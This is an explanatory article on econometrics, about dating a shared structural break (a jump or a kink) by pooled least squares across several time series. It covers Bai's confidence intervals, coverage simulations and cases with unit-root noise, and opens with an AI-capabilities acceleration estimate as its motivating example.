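# Estimating a common break date by pooling several time series

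## What is a break date, and why is one series a poor guide to it?

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that growth in the group's capability index nearly doubled in April 2024. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, about 17 months.

A break date is when the level or slope of a series changes. Economists estimate break dates for growth, inflation and productivity, usually to find out what caused the change or to decide which past data still help with forecasting. A single series often gives a date as imprecise as Epoch AI's. If several series changed at the same time, a researcher can estimate one date from all of them together (pooling), which can make the estimate much more precise. The gain in precision depends on how the estimate works in a single series and what limits its precision there.

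### Jumps, kinks and noise

A jump is a break in which the mean of a series moves at once to a new level. The series 10, 10, 10, 10, 13, 13, 13, 13 has a jump after its fourth observation. A kink is a break in which the slope of a trend changes but the line stays connected. The series 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 has a kink because it rises by 1 per period up to the fourth observation and by 2 per period afterwards. By convention, the break date is the last period of the old regime, so it is 4 in both cases. The break size, δ, is the change in the mean or the slope, which is 3 for the jump and 1 for the kink.

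Epoch AI's 2024 date marks a kink because the analysis joined two straight lines at the break. A series can also jump and change slope at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

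Observations scatter around their mean or trend, and σ is the standard deviation of this noise. How well we can date a break depends much more on the ratio of δ to σ than on δ alone. A jump of 3 is easy to see when σ is 0.5 but nearly invisible when σ is 6.

A panel is a set of N series, each observed over T periods, such as the quarterly growth rates of 20 countries over 100 quarters. A single series is a panel with N = 1.

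Because the data are noisy, an estimated date needs a confidence interval, a range of dates computed from the data. The interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which a range computed this way contains the true date. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but intervals for break dates often have less.

### Dating a break by least squares

The usual way to estimate a break date is to search over candidate dates, as Hansen (2012) describes in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures on forecasting. For each candidate date, the researcher fits the model separately to the observations before and after it, which for a jump means computing two averages. The researcher then squares the residuals (the observations minus the fitted values) and adds them up. The estimated break date is the candidate with the smallest sum.

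An invented series has eight observations: 3, 5, 4, 4, 7, 6, 8, 7. With a candidate break date of 4, the first four observations average 4 and the last four average 7. The residuals are −1, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 1, 0, and their squares add up to 4. The table gives this sum for all seven candidate dates. Its last column gives the sums when the fifth observation is 5 instead of 7.

| Candidate date | Average before | Average after | Sum of squared residuals | Sum if the fifth observation is 5 |
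|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.86 | 14.86 | 13.71 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 16.00 | 15.33 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 6.40 | 11.20 | 12.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 7.00 | **4.00** | 7.00 |
| 5 | 4.60 | 7.00 | 11.20 | **4.80** |
| 6 | 4.83 | 7.50 | 11.33 | 6.00 |
| 7 | 5.29 | 7.00 | 19.43 | 16.00 |

In the original data, the sum is much lower at date 4 than at any other candidate date. One low observation just after the break is enough to move the estimate to date 5 and flatten the curve, so that dates 4, 5 and 6 fit almost equally well. Hansen therefore recommends plotting the sum against the candidate date to see whether it forms a sharp V, which means the data determine the date precisely, or a shallow bowl, which means they do not.

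The search for a kink is the same, except that the researcher fits two lines that meet at the candidate date. Epoch AI tried 5,000 candidate dates this way, fitting the lines to the 17 models that had each set a new record on the index.

### Why a longer record does not sharpen the date

Lengthening the record of a single series at either end does not improve the estimated date of a jump, although more data does improve an average.

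Compare the true break date with a false candidate ℓ periods later. Both candidates put all the early observations in the old regime and all the late ones in the new. They differ only over the ℓ observations in between, so (leaving aside small changes in the fitted averages) only those observations can tell the two dates apart. If e₁, …, e_ℓ are the noise terms in those periods, the false date's sum of squared residuals exceeds the true date's by

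ℓδ² + 2δ(e₁ + … + e_ℓ).

The first term favours the true date and grows in proportion to ℓ. The second is random, with a standard deviation of 2δσ√ℓ. When the noise terms are negative enough, the total falls below zero and the false date fits better. The expression does not include T, the length of the record.

With normally distributed noise and a jump of one standard deviation, a date one period too late fits better than the true date in 31% of samples. A date four periods too late does so in 16%, and one 16 periods too late in about 2%. If the jump is half as large, the last two figures apply to dates 16 and 64 periods too late, so halving the jump quadruples the distance at which a false date has the same chance of fitting better. Each figure compares the true date with only one false date, but to be chosen, the true date must fit better than every false date, both earlier and later.

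Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, similarly give the general result that, under the standard assumptions, only observations near a break matter for inference about its date. More observations from twenty years earlier improve the estimate of the old mean, but they do not help determine when that mean stopped applying.

An estimator is consistent if, as the data accumulate, the probability of missing the true value by more than any given margin falls to zero. Least squares gives a consistent estimate of the break fraction, which is the break date divided by the length of the record, T, but not of the break date itself. According to *Estimation of Models with One Structural Change*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, the error in the date is of order 1/δ² for a given level of noise, however long the record, and the error in the fraction is that quantity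 divided by T. If the date is uncertain by 11 months either way, that is 11% of a 100-month record but 1.1% of a 1,000-month record. The fraction is ten times as precise in the longer record, but the calendar date, which is needed to find out what caused the change, is still uncertain by 11 months.

Bai (2010) points out in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data* that a single series cannot identify a break followed by only one observation, because a change in regime and one unusual value look the same. Waiting for a few more periods does help in this case, since the new observations are close to the break.

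### The interval for a jump in one series

The standard interval comes from Bai (1997), in *Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models*. For a jump in a series whose noise is uncorrelated from one period to the next, the 95% interval is approximately

estimated date ± 11σ²/δ² periods.

For a 90% interval, 7.7 replaces 11. The researcher does not know σ or δ and uses estimates of both. Because the ratio of σ to δ is squared, doubling it makes the interval about four times as wide, the same quadrupling as in the comparison of candidate dates.

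| Size of the jump | 90% interval, periods either side | 95% interval, periods either side |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 1.9 | 2.75 |
| σ | 7.7 | 11 |
| σ/2 | 31 | 44 |
| σ/4 | 123 | 176 |

Jumps in the lower half of the table are common in economics, and they can be important. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point* (2018) gives the example of US output. Between 1970 and mid-2018, quarterly growth in real gross domestic product (GDP) averaged 0.68%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A fall of 0.25 points in the quarterly mean, or about one percentage point a year, would be a major change for an economy, but it is less than a third of a standard deviation. If we assume growth is uncorrelated over time, the formula gives an interval that extends 113 quarters, or about 28 years, on either side of the estimate. The full interval would be longer than the whole record, which has 194 quarters.

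Correlation over time usually makes the break date harder to estimate. When a high value tends to follow another high value, a run of noise can look like a new level, and the σ² in the formula must be replaced by the long-run variance, which is larger. The University of Washington notes describe simulations with 100 periods and a jump of 2, in which the estimated dates became more spread out as the correlation between neighbouring noise terms rose from −0.6 to 0.6. The formula is different for kinks, because the two lines meet at the break and are still close together in the periods just after it.

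The number 11 comes from an approximation for small breaks. For a jump of fixed size, the exact distribution of the estimated date depends on the noise distribution, which is unknown. Econometricians avoid this problem by imagining ever longer records in which the jump becomes ever smaller. A small jump spreads the uncertainty about the date over many observations, and the sum of many noise terms is close to normal whatever the distribution of each. The formula may be inaccurate for very large jumps, where only one or two observations matter, but this does little harm because the interval is then short anyway.

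In the imaginary sequence, the jump shrinks so slowly that its existence is never in doubt, but many real breaks are less obvious. Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break*, calculated how often the 95% interval contains the true date of such breaks. Their results depend on the jump in standard deviations multiplied by the square root of T, so they can be converted to a record of 100 periods with the break in the middle. In that record, the interval contains the true date 56% of the time for a jump of 0.4σ, 86% for 0.8σ, 93% for 1.2σ and 94% for 1.6σ. Coverage is close to 95% only for jumps well above one standard deviation, and it is lower when the break is towards one end of the record.

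In Bai's 2010 simulations of one series with 100 periods and jumps drawn at random between −σ and σ, the nominal 95% interval had a median length of 39 periods and still missed the true date in 28% of samples. Casini and Perron (2019), in *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Structural Change Models*, attribute this failure to the shape of the distribution of estimated dates. When the break is small, the distribution has three peaks instead of one, and the standard theory understates the uncertainty. For a small break in a single series, ±11σ²/δ² is therefore better read as a lower bound on the uncertainty. Methods with better coverage exist, but they mostly give wider intervals.

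### Dating a break is not the same as testing for one

The least-squares search returns a date for any series, including pure noise, because some candidate always has the smallest sum. Testing whether a break exists is a separate problem from estimating its date, and Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists the two as separate innovations. A test compares the fit with a break to the fit without one. In the eight original observations above, the sum of squared residuals is 22 with a single average and 4 with a break at date 4. But searching for the best date is bound to produce some improvement by luck. The test therefore compares the largest improvement over all candidate dates with a stricter threshold than it would use for a date fixed in advance.

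A break can be easy to detect but hard to date precisely. A standard test detects Elliott and Müller's jump of 0.8σ in 100 periods 95% of the time, yet the formula gives an interval for the date that extends 17 periods on either side. A longer record makes a break much easier to detect but does little to pin down its date. With a jump of 0.4σ, the same test finds the break in 44% of samples of 100 periods and in 95% of samples of 400. The interval extends 69 periods on either side in both cases, although the longer record raises its coverage from 56% to 86%.

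An interval can also be narrow when the break itself is doubtful. Hansen looked for a break in a model for forecasting US GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. By the usual threshold, the break looked highly significant, with a p-value of 0.008. When Hansen instead simulated data without a break to see how large the test statistic could become by chance, the p-value rose to 0.106, too high to reject stability at the usual levels. The least-squares break date, where the sum of squared residuals is lowest, was the end of 1980, but the minimum was poorly defined, which Hansen calls consistent with a weak break or none. The standard 90% interval still ran only from mid-1979 to mid-1982, because the formula assumes a break exists. Elliott and Müller's alternative method gave a range from 1981 to 2011, which excludes the least-squares date.

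## Why does a shared jump become easier to date with more series?

Only observations near a jump help to date it, and another series that jumped at the same time adds more of them, whereas a longer record of one series does not. Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock (1998), in *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series*, derived confidence intervals for the date of a single break shared by several series. The interval does not narrow as the record gets longer, but its width is inversely related to the number of series that share the break. Twice as many equally informative series give an interval about half as wide.

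The extra series help even a researcher who only wants to date the break in one of them. Kim, Qu and Perron (2026), whose paper *sysbreak* describes software for dating breaks in systems of equations, credit the 1998 work with showing that ancillary equations make the estimated date more precise. Their own methods suit a few series with a long record. Bai's 2010 paper deals with panels of many series, and its model is simple enough to show where the gain in precision comes from.

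### One sum of squares for all the series

In Bai's model, series i has mean μᵢ₁ up to the break date and μᵢ₂ afterwards, so its jump is δᵢ = μᵢ₂ − μᵢ₁. All the series share the break date, but their levels, noise, and jump sizes and directions can differ. Bai's example is an oil price shock, which may raise growth in countries that export oil and lower it in countries that import it.

The noise in each series has a mean of zero and a variance that does not change at the break. It may be correlated over time, provided the correlation decays fast enough. Pooling depends most on the assumption that the noise is independent across series. Weak correlation between series does little harm, but strong correlation reduces the gain from pooling.

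The least-squares search is the same as for one series, except that the researcher adds up the squared residuals of all the series at each candidate date and chooses the date with the smallest total.

Two invented series illustrate this. The rising series, 3, 5, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 7, is the altered series from the earlier example. Its low fifth observation moved the estimate from date 4 to date 5. The falling series is 9, 10, 9, 7, 6, 6, 5, 7. Its true mean drops from 9 to 6 after the fourth period, but the fourth observation happens to be low, so the drop seems to come one period early.

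| Candidate date | Rising series | Falling series | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.71 | 18.86 | 32.57 |
| 2 | 15.33 | 9.83 | 25.17 |
| 3 | 12.00 | **3.47** | 15.47 |
| 4 | 7.00 | 6.75 | **13.75** |
| 5 | **4.80** | 12.80 | 17.60 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 16.83 | 22.83 |
| 7 | 16.00 | 21.71 | 37.71 |

The rising series alone gives date 5 and the falling series alone gives date 3, and both are wrong. Date 3 fits the rising series badly and date 5 fits the falling series badly, so the total misfit is smallest at date 4, the true date.

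The pooled sum adds the squared residuals from separate fits to each series, so jumps in opposite directions both help to date the break. Averaging the two series period by period would have hidden the break, because the rise of 3 and the fall of 3 cancel, leaving the average with a true mean of 6.5 throughout.

### Why the interval shrinks in proportion to the number of series

Compare the true date with a false candidate m periods later, as before. The false date puts m observations of every series in the wrong regime. Leaving aside small changes in the fitted averages, its total exceeds the true date's total by

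mΣδᵢ² + 2Σδᵢ(eᵢ₁ + … + eᵢₘ),

where Σ adds over the N series and eᵢ₁, …, eᵢₘ are the noise terms of series i in those m periods.

The first term is the penalty for moving the date, equal to m times the sum of the squared jumps. The second term is random, and its standard deviation, 2√(mΣδᵢ²σᵢ²), grows only with the square root of m.

Now suppose all N series have the same δ and the same σ. The cost is N times what it would be in one series. The random term is only √N times as large, because independent noise terms partly cancel. The cost divided by the standard deviation of the random term is

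√(mN) × δ/2σ,

which depends on m and N only through their product. With normal noise, a date m periods off in a panel of N series is therefore as likely to beat the true date as a date mN periods off in a single series. For a jump of one standard deviation, a single series favours a date four periods too late over the true date in 16% of samples. With four series, that is the chance for a date one period too late, and the chance for a date four periods too late drops to 2%.

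Doubling the number of series halves the interval for a break date. By contrast, the standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times the data. The interval shrinks faster because it is proportional to the square of σ/δ, the ratio of noise to jump size. Four series with equal jumps carry as much information about the date as one series with the same jump and half the noise, and halving the noise cuts the interval to a quarter.

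The argument fails if the noise does not cancel across series. If every series had the same noise terms, the random part would also grow by a factor of N, and the extra series would not help date the break.

### Bai's interval

Bai measures the information in a panel by the scale

A = (Σδᵢ²)² / Σ(δᵢ²σᵢ²).

When all the series have the same σ, A is Σδᵢ²/σ², the sum of the squared jumps, with each jump measured in standard deviations. The interval extends 7/A periods on either side of the estimated date for 90% confidence, 11/A for 95% and 20/A for 99%.

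With one series, A is δ²/σ² and the 95% interval is the usual ±11σ²/δ². Bai found the three constants by simulating the dating error 100,000 times with A = 1. The error was at most 7 periods in about 90% of the draws, 11 in 95% and 20 in 99%. The 90% constant is 7 instead of 7.7 because the simulated errors are whole numbers of periods.

If every series jumps by one standard deviation, A equals the number of series:

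| | 1 series | 4 series | 10 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 90% interval, periods either side | 7 | 1.75 | 0.7 |
| 95% interval, periods either side | 11 | 2.75 | 1.1 |
| 99% interval, periods either side | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that a date one period late beats the true date | 31% | 16% | 6% |

Break dates are whole periods, and Bai rounds the ends of the interval outwards, so the shortest possible interval contains the estimate and one date on either side. In monthly data, the 95% interval would cover 23 months with one series, seven with four series and five with ten.

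Pooling can also help when a single series says almost nothing about the date of the break. The fall of 0.25 points in quarterly US GDP growth gave an interval of 113 quarters on either side of the estimated date. If 28 countries had the same fall at the same time, with the same amount of noise, the interval would extend only four quarters on either side. But growth rates in different countries tend to move together, so the real gain would be smaller.

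Because A depends on squared jumps, a few large jumps can matter more than many small ones. With equal noise, a series that jumps by 2σ contributes as much as four series that jump by σ, or 16 that jump by σ/2. Adding a very noisy series can widen the interval. For example, one series with δ = 1 and σ = 1 gives A = 1 and a 95% interval of 11 periods either side. Adding a second series with δ = 1 and σ = 3 lowers A to 2²/(1 + 9) = 0.4 and widens the interval to 27.5 periods either side. The noisy series dominates the pooled sum of squares but adds little information about the date. Giving noisier series less weight solves this problem.

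The interval for the shared break date does not require normal noise, because a panel has N noise terms in every period and their sum is close to normal when N is large. For the same reason, the uncertainty does not have to cover many periods, as it does for the interval from one series.

### When the estimated date is exactly right

Bai proves that the probability of the estimated date equalling the true date approaches 1 as the number of series, N, grows. The estimator is therefore consistent for the date itself, which is generally not possible with a single time series, as Boldea and Hall (2025) also note in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*.

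The theorem holds even if T is small and only one observation follows the break. A single series cannot identify the break in that case. With many independent series, noise is unlikely to produce unusual observations in nearly all of them in the same period.

Bai's simulations with ten periods illustrate this. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the jumps are random numbers between −2 and 2, with an average square of 4/3. Suppose we knew the old means and measured how far the first observation after the break lies from them. In one series without a jump, the squared distance averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the 1.3 that a jump adds on average is easy to miss. In 100 series without jumps, the squared distances add up to about 100, with a standard deviation of 14. The jumps raise the total to about 233, which noise alone would almost never produce. When Bai put the break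 in the middle of the ten periods, the estimate from 100 series was right in every sample. Precision also improved with more series when the break came after the ninth period, which left only one observation in the new regime.

The theorem requires the summed squared jumps, Σδᵢ², to grow faster than √N as N grows. The square root appears because, even without any jumps, the summed squared noise in one period varies by an amount proportional to √N, and the contribution of the jumps has to be large relative to that variation. If the jumps are similar in size, the condition holds whenever a fixed share of the series break, even a small share. It also holds if the share shrinks, as long as the number of series that break grows faster than √N.

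If the record length T is sufficiently large compared with N, a weaker condition is enough, and Σδᵢ² only has to grow without limit, however slowly. More periods make the average of each series more precise, so the averages change less from one candidate date to the next and add less noise to the comparison. A longer record therefore helps somewhat to date the break in a large panel, although it does little in a single series.

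These statements describe ever larger panels, but real panels have a fixed size. Bhattacharjee, Banerjee and Michailidis (2017), in *Common change point estimation in panel data*, distinguish three cases by how Σδᵢ² behaves as the panel grows. If the sum grows without limit, the estimate is eventually exact. If the sum settles at a positive value, the error typically stays within a limited number of periods. If the sum shrinks towards zero, the error in periods grows. A researcher with one data set cannot know which case fits it best. Bai's interval comes from the middle case, in which the individual jumps shrink as the number of series rises and their summed squares approach a constant. Bai considers this a good approximation for panels with a moderate number of series.

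### Not every series has to break

A series without a jump adds nothing to Σδᵢ², so in a long record it neither helps nor does much harm. In *Dating the Break in High-dimensional Data*, Wang and Shao (2020) compared simulations in which all 50 or 150 series jumped with simulations in which only five did, but by enough to give the same Σδᵢ². The errors in the estimated date were very similar in the two cases, both for Bai's least-squares method and for an alternative that Wang and Shao propose.

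After estimating the shared date, a researcher can use an ordinary Chow test, which compares a series before and after a known date, to find which series changed. This test normally finds changes too often if the researcher chose the date by searching the same data. Bai argues that in a large panel, any one series has so little influence on the pooled date that the usual thresholds still apply. A more cautious method is to test each series using a date estimated from the other N − 1.

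### How well the interval works in simulations

Bai simulated panels of 100 periods with a break in the middle. As in the earlier one-series results, the jumps were random numbers between −σ and σ. The table gives results for normal noise, based on 5,000 samples for each number of series. Length is the median number of dates in the interval.

| Number of series | 90% interval: length | 90% interval: coverage | 95% interval: length | 95% interval: coverage | 99% interval: length | 99% interval: coverage |
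|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 64% | 39 | 72% | 70 | 81% |
| 5 | 9 | 83% | 13 | 89% | 23 | 95% |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 7 | 93% | 13 | 98% |
| 15 | 5 | 94% | 7 | 97% | 9 | 99% |
| 20 | 3 | 95% | 5 | 98% | 7 | 99% |

The interval lengths in the simulations agree well with the formula. The average squared jump in this range is σ²/3, so A is about N/3 and the 95% interval should extend about 33/N periods on either side. That is 6.6 periods for five series, 3.3 for ten and 1.7 for 20. The median simulated intervals extend 6, 3 and 2 periods.

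Coverage rises as the intervals shrink, although a shorter interval normally contains the true value less often. With one series, the jump is smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation in a quarter of the samples, and the standard interval is unreliable for such small breaks. With ten series, some jumps will almost always be large enough to date the break. Rounding outwards also raises coverage when the interval is only a few dates long, which helps explain why the 95% interval covers the true date 98% of the time with 20 series. Skewed or heavy-tailed noise made little difference. With 20 series, the 95% interval's coverage was 96% for skewed noise and 97% for heavy-tailed noise.

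These panels have at least five times as many periods as series, which suits the method because Bai's theory for the interval requires N to be small compared with T. Wang and Shao tried panels of 50 or 150 series over 50 to 200 periods, with jumps between −0.5 and 0.5 standard deviations, and found that Bai's interval contained the true date much less often than it should.

Part of the difficulty comes from having to estimate the jumps. Each estimate contains some error, which counts as extra signal when the estimate is squared. For a break in the middle of the record, this adds about 4N/T to the estimate of A. With 20 series and 100 periods, it adds 0.8 to a true value of about 6.7. With 150 series, 50 periods and Wang and Shao's smaller jumps, it adds 12 to a true value of about 12.5, so the interval is only about half as long as it should be. Wang and Shao got better coverage from bootstrap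 intervals, which are computed by simulating new data from the fitted model.

The need for a long record also limits what can be done soon after a break. A large panel can identify a break from a single observation after it, but Casini and Perron point out that only consistency has been established when the break may fall anywhere in the record. In that case, the theory supports an estimated date but does not provide a confidence interval for it.

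Bai's interval also applies only to changes in the mean. *Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panels and the Stock Market Reaction* (2021) notes that most papers on panels prove consistency but do not derive the distribution needed for an interval. In *Estimation and Identification of Change Points in Panel Models*, Baltagi, Kao and Liu (2015) study regressions in which the relationship between two variables changes. They show that the dating error still shrinks in proportion to 1/N if the variables and the noise are stationary, meaning that they keep returning to a stable average. If the noise is a random walk, which has no stable average, the error is of order T/N, so a longer record makes the date harder to find and the number of series must be large compared with the number of periods.

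### Why not date each series and average the results?

Bai advises against estimating a date for each series separately and averaging the results, because the search returns a date even for series that never broke. Averaging would have worked in the example with the rising and falling series, where the estimates of 5 and 3 average to the correct date, 4.

Suppose ten series cover 100 periods, and five of them have a large jump after period 80. The other five have no break, so their estimated dates are scattered over the whole record and average about 50. The average of all ten dates is about 65, and adding more series in the same proportions only brings it closer to 65. In the pooled sum, the series without a break fit about equally well at every date, so they hardly affect which date is chosen. Very small jumps can also distort the average, because their estimated dates can land far from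 the break.

Even if every series has a clear jump, averaging separately estimated dates uses the data less well than pooling the series. Averaging N independent dates reduces their typical error by a factor of √N, while pooling reduces it by a factor of about N. With ten series, these factors are about three and ten. Averaging uses only the best-fitting date from each series and ignores how well the other dates fit. The rising series fits almost as well at date 6 as at date 5, but much worse at date 3, and the pooled sum includes these differences.

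## How much does pooling help when only the slope changes?

Pooling four equally informative series cuts the interval for the date of a shared jump to a quarter of its length, but only halves the interval for a shared kink. A longer record makes a kink easier to date, but not a jump. Both differences arise because the observations that help date a kink are spread over the whole record.

### A kink is where two lines cross

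A jump immediately moves the observations δ away from the old mean, whereas a kink moves them away from the old line gradually. If the slope rises by 0.1 per period and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the first observation after the break lies on average 0.1 above the old line, and the fifth lies 0.5 above. The gap takes ten periods to reach one standard deviation. Observations close to the break therefore fit either line almost equally well and hardly help to distinguish one possible break date from the next.

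Observations far from the break help date it because they help determine the two lines, which cross at the break. The precision of the date depends on how accurately we know each line's height at that point. If a straight line is fitted to n observations with independent noise of standard deviation σ, its estimated height at either end has a standard error of about 2σ/√n, twice that of the observations' average.

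Suppose the break comes after a fraction λ of the record, so that Tλ observations determine the old line and T(1−λ) the new one. Without noise, the two fitted lines would meet exactly at the break date. With noise there is a gap between them at that date, and its variance is

4σ²/(Tλ) + 4σ²/(T(1−λ)) = 4σ²/(Tλ(1−λ)).

The distance between the lines changes by |δ| per period, so a gap of g moves the crossing point by g/|δ| periods. Dividing the standard deviation of the gap by |δ| gives

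standard deviation of the estimated date = 2σ / (|δ|√(Tλ(1−λ))).

The formal result comes from *Structural breaks with deterministic and stochastic trends* (Perron and Zhu, 2005). *Essays on Estimation and Inference in Models with Deterministic Trends* (Yang, 2010) writes out their limiting distribution for stationary noise, and that distribution implies this formula. *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System* (Kim, Oka and colleagues, 2018) extends the theory to several series in a study of global temperatures. For one series with one break, its result matches Perron and Zhu's.

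The estimated date is approximately normally distributed, which Kim and colleagues describe as rare in problems of structural change. The 95% interval is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.

### An example with numbers

With 100 monthly observations, σ = 1, and a slope that rises by 0.1 per month halfway through, Tλ(1−λ) is 25 and the standard deviation of the estimated break date is 2/(0.1 × 5) = 4 months. The table changes one feature of this example at a time.

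| Example | Standard deviation, months | 95% interval, months either side |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| Slope rises by 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| σ = 2 | 8.0 | 15.7 |
| 400 months, break still in the middle | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Break after month 90 of 100 | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| Correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring noise terms | 8.0 | 15.7 |

Doubling the noise doubles the interval for a kink but quadruples it for a jump. Quadrupling the length of the record halves the interval for a kink, so with stationary noise, a long enough record of a single series can date a kink as precisely as we like. The interval would also halve if the original 100 months contained 400 evenly spaced observations with independent noise.

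Recent kinks are hard to date. When the break comes after month 90, only ten observations determine the new line, so its height at the break is uncertain.

If the noise is correlated over time, the long-run standard deviation replaces σ, as it does for a jump. When neighbouring noise terms have a correlation of 0.6, and the correlation decays geometrically as the gap between terms grows, the long-run standard deviation is √(1.6/0.4) = 2 times the ordinary one. Kim and colleagues vary the correlation in their simulations but hold the long-run variance at 1, because the precision of the date depends on the size of the break relative to that variance.

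The formula is unreliable for small kinks. Yang simulated records of 100 periods with slope changes between 0 and 0.1 and found that the estimated dates were not normally distributed and had complicated tails. For a slope change of 0.02 with σ = 1, the formula gives an interval of 39 periods on either side of the estimated date. The record has only 50 periods on each side of the break, so the interval mainly shows that the data cannot date the kink.

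Yang shows that if a series has two kinks and the researcher searches for one, the estimate generally does not settle on either true date as the record grows. If the breaks were jumps, it would settle on one of them. For example, if the slope rises by the same amount one third and two thirds of the way through the record, the single kink that fits best is halfway through, where the slope does not change.

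### Why N series narrow the interval by √N

For a jump, the penalty for moving the date by m periods is mδ². For a kink, the same move shifts the whole new line up or down by m|δ|. Refitting the lines absorbs part of this shift, and the remaining penalty is approximately

m²δ²Tλ(1−λ)/4.

When only the slope changes, the penalty for choosing a false date m periods from the true one grows with the square of m, so the sum of squared residuals is shaped like a bowl around the true date instead of a V. The random term that can make the false date fit better has a standard deviation of m|δ|σ√(Tλ(1−λ)).

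With N independent series that have the same δ and σ, the ratio of the penalty to the standard deviation of the random term is √N times as large as with one series:

m√N × |δ|√(Tλ(1−λ))/4σ.

For a jump, the ratio was √(mN) × δ/2σ, so quadrupling N had the same effect as quadrupling m. For a kink, quadrupling N has the same effect as doubling m. In the monthly example, a date four months too late fits better than the true date in 31% of samples with one series and in 16% with four series.

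The next table compares a jump of one standard deviation with the kink from the monthly example.

| Number of series | Jump: 95% interval, periods either side | Kink: 95% interval, periods either side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Pooling narrows the interval for the break date more slowly when only the slope changes (a kink) than when the level changes (a jump). Cutting the interval to a tenth of its single-series width takes 100 series for a kink and ten for a jump. One series dates this kink more precisely than this jump, but four series date the jump more precisely. The slower rate applies to Epoch AI's 2024 kink.

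With a clear kink, unlike a jump, averaging separately estimated dates can work about as well as pooling. Near its lowest point, each series' sum of squared residuals is roughly a parabola, and a sum of parabolas is lowest at a weighted average of their low points. Each series' weight is the inverse of the variance of its estimated date. Series without a kink would still distort a plain average.

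### One clean series can outweigh several noisy ones

The precisions of independent series add up. If δᵢ and σᵢ are the slope change and noise of series i, the precision of the pooled date is

Tλ(1−λ)/4 × Σ(δᵢ²/σᵢ²).

Suppose four series of 100 months each have a slope that changes by 0.1 per month at the midpoint. The noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 in one series and σ = 2 in the other three. The break date estimated from the cleaner series alone has a precision (inverse variance) of 1/4, compared with 1/64 for each noisy series, so it would take 16 noisy series to match the cleaner one.

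| Data used | Standard deviation, months | 95% interval, months either side |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy series | 8.0 | 15.7 |
| Three noisy series | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| The clean series | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| All four, weighted by 1/σᵢ² | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| All four, unweighted | 3.5 | 6.9 |

Adding the noisy series to the clean one shortens the interval by only 8%, and only if the researcher divides each series' squared residuals by its noise variance before summing them. Without these weights, the pooled date is less precise than the date from the clean series alone. The standard deviation of the unweighted pooled date is 2/√(ATλ(1−λ)), where A is Bai's scale with slope changes in place of jumps. The interval's width is proportional to 1/√A for a kink, compared with 1/A for a jump.

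### Shocks that never fade

So far, the noise has been stationary. If it has a unit root, each shock moves the level of the series permanently. The simplest case is a random walk, the sum of all past shocks. Perron and Zhu also cover this case, and their result, as Yang writes it out, gives

standard deviation of the estimated date ≈ 0.37ω√T/|δ|,

where ω is the standard deviation of the shocks (the long-run one if they are correlated over time). The square root of T is now in the numerator, so a longer record makes the calendar date less certain. Distant observations have accumulated many shocks since the break, and the least-squares fit gives them as much weight as the others.

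Suppose the slope rises by 0.1 and the noise is a random walk whose shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2. Lengthening the record from 100 to 400 periods then doubles the standard deviation of the estimated break date, from 7.3 periods to 14.6. In the stationary example, the same extension halved it, from 4 periods to 2.

Even similar series can fall under different cases. Yang follows Perron and Zhu in treating the logarithm of real GDP per head as a unit-root series in Italy, Norway and Sweden, and as stationary around a trend in Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

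A researcher can also analyse the changes from one period to the next, which is called differencing. This turns a kink in the level into a jump in the growth rate, and random-walk noise into independent noise. In the example, the jump is 0.1 and the noise 0.2, so the 95% interval for one series is 44 periods either side, whatever the length of the record. With a record of 100 periods, the original series gives an interval of 14 periods either side, and this interval stays shorter than the differenced one until the record reaches about 950 periods.

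Yang found a similar pattern in simulations of 100 periods with shocks of 1. When the slope change was 0.2, the estimated dates from the original series had a single peak at the true date, while those from the differenced series also clustered at both ends of the record. For large slope changes, the differenced series gave more estimates close to the true date.

Pooling changes this comparison, because the width of the interval for a jump is proportional to 1/N. With ten independent series, the formulas give 4.5 periods either side for the original data and 4.4 for the differenced data, and with 20 series they give 3.2 and 2.2. Differencing suits only noise with a unit root. In the stationary example, it would leave a jump of 0.1 in noise with a standard deviation of 1.4.

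### Rates of convergence in large panels

Kim (2011), in *Estimating a common deterministic time trend break in large panels*, uses pooled least squares to estimate the date at which the linear trends of all series in a panel break. The intercept, the slope or both may change. Kim finds that the estimated date converges faster when the noise is stationary than when it has a unit root. If the noise is independent across series, the rate also improves with the number of series. But if a common factor affects the noise in every series, and the size of its effect on each series is correlated with that series' break size, the rate is the same as for a single series.

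For connected trends with independent, stationary noise, the typical error in the date is proportional to 1/√(NT), so doubling the number of series helps as much as doubling the length of the record. If the noise has a unit root instead, the error is proportional to √(T/N) and vanishes only if the number of series grows faster than the number of periods. If only the intercept changes and the noise is stationary, the error is proportional to 1/N, as for a jump in a series without a trend.

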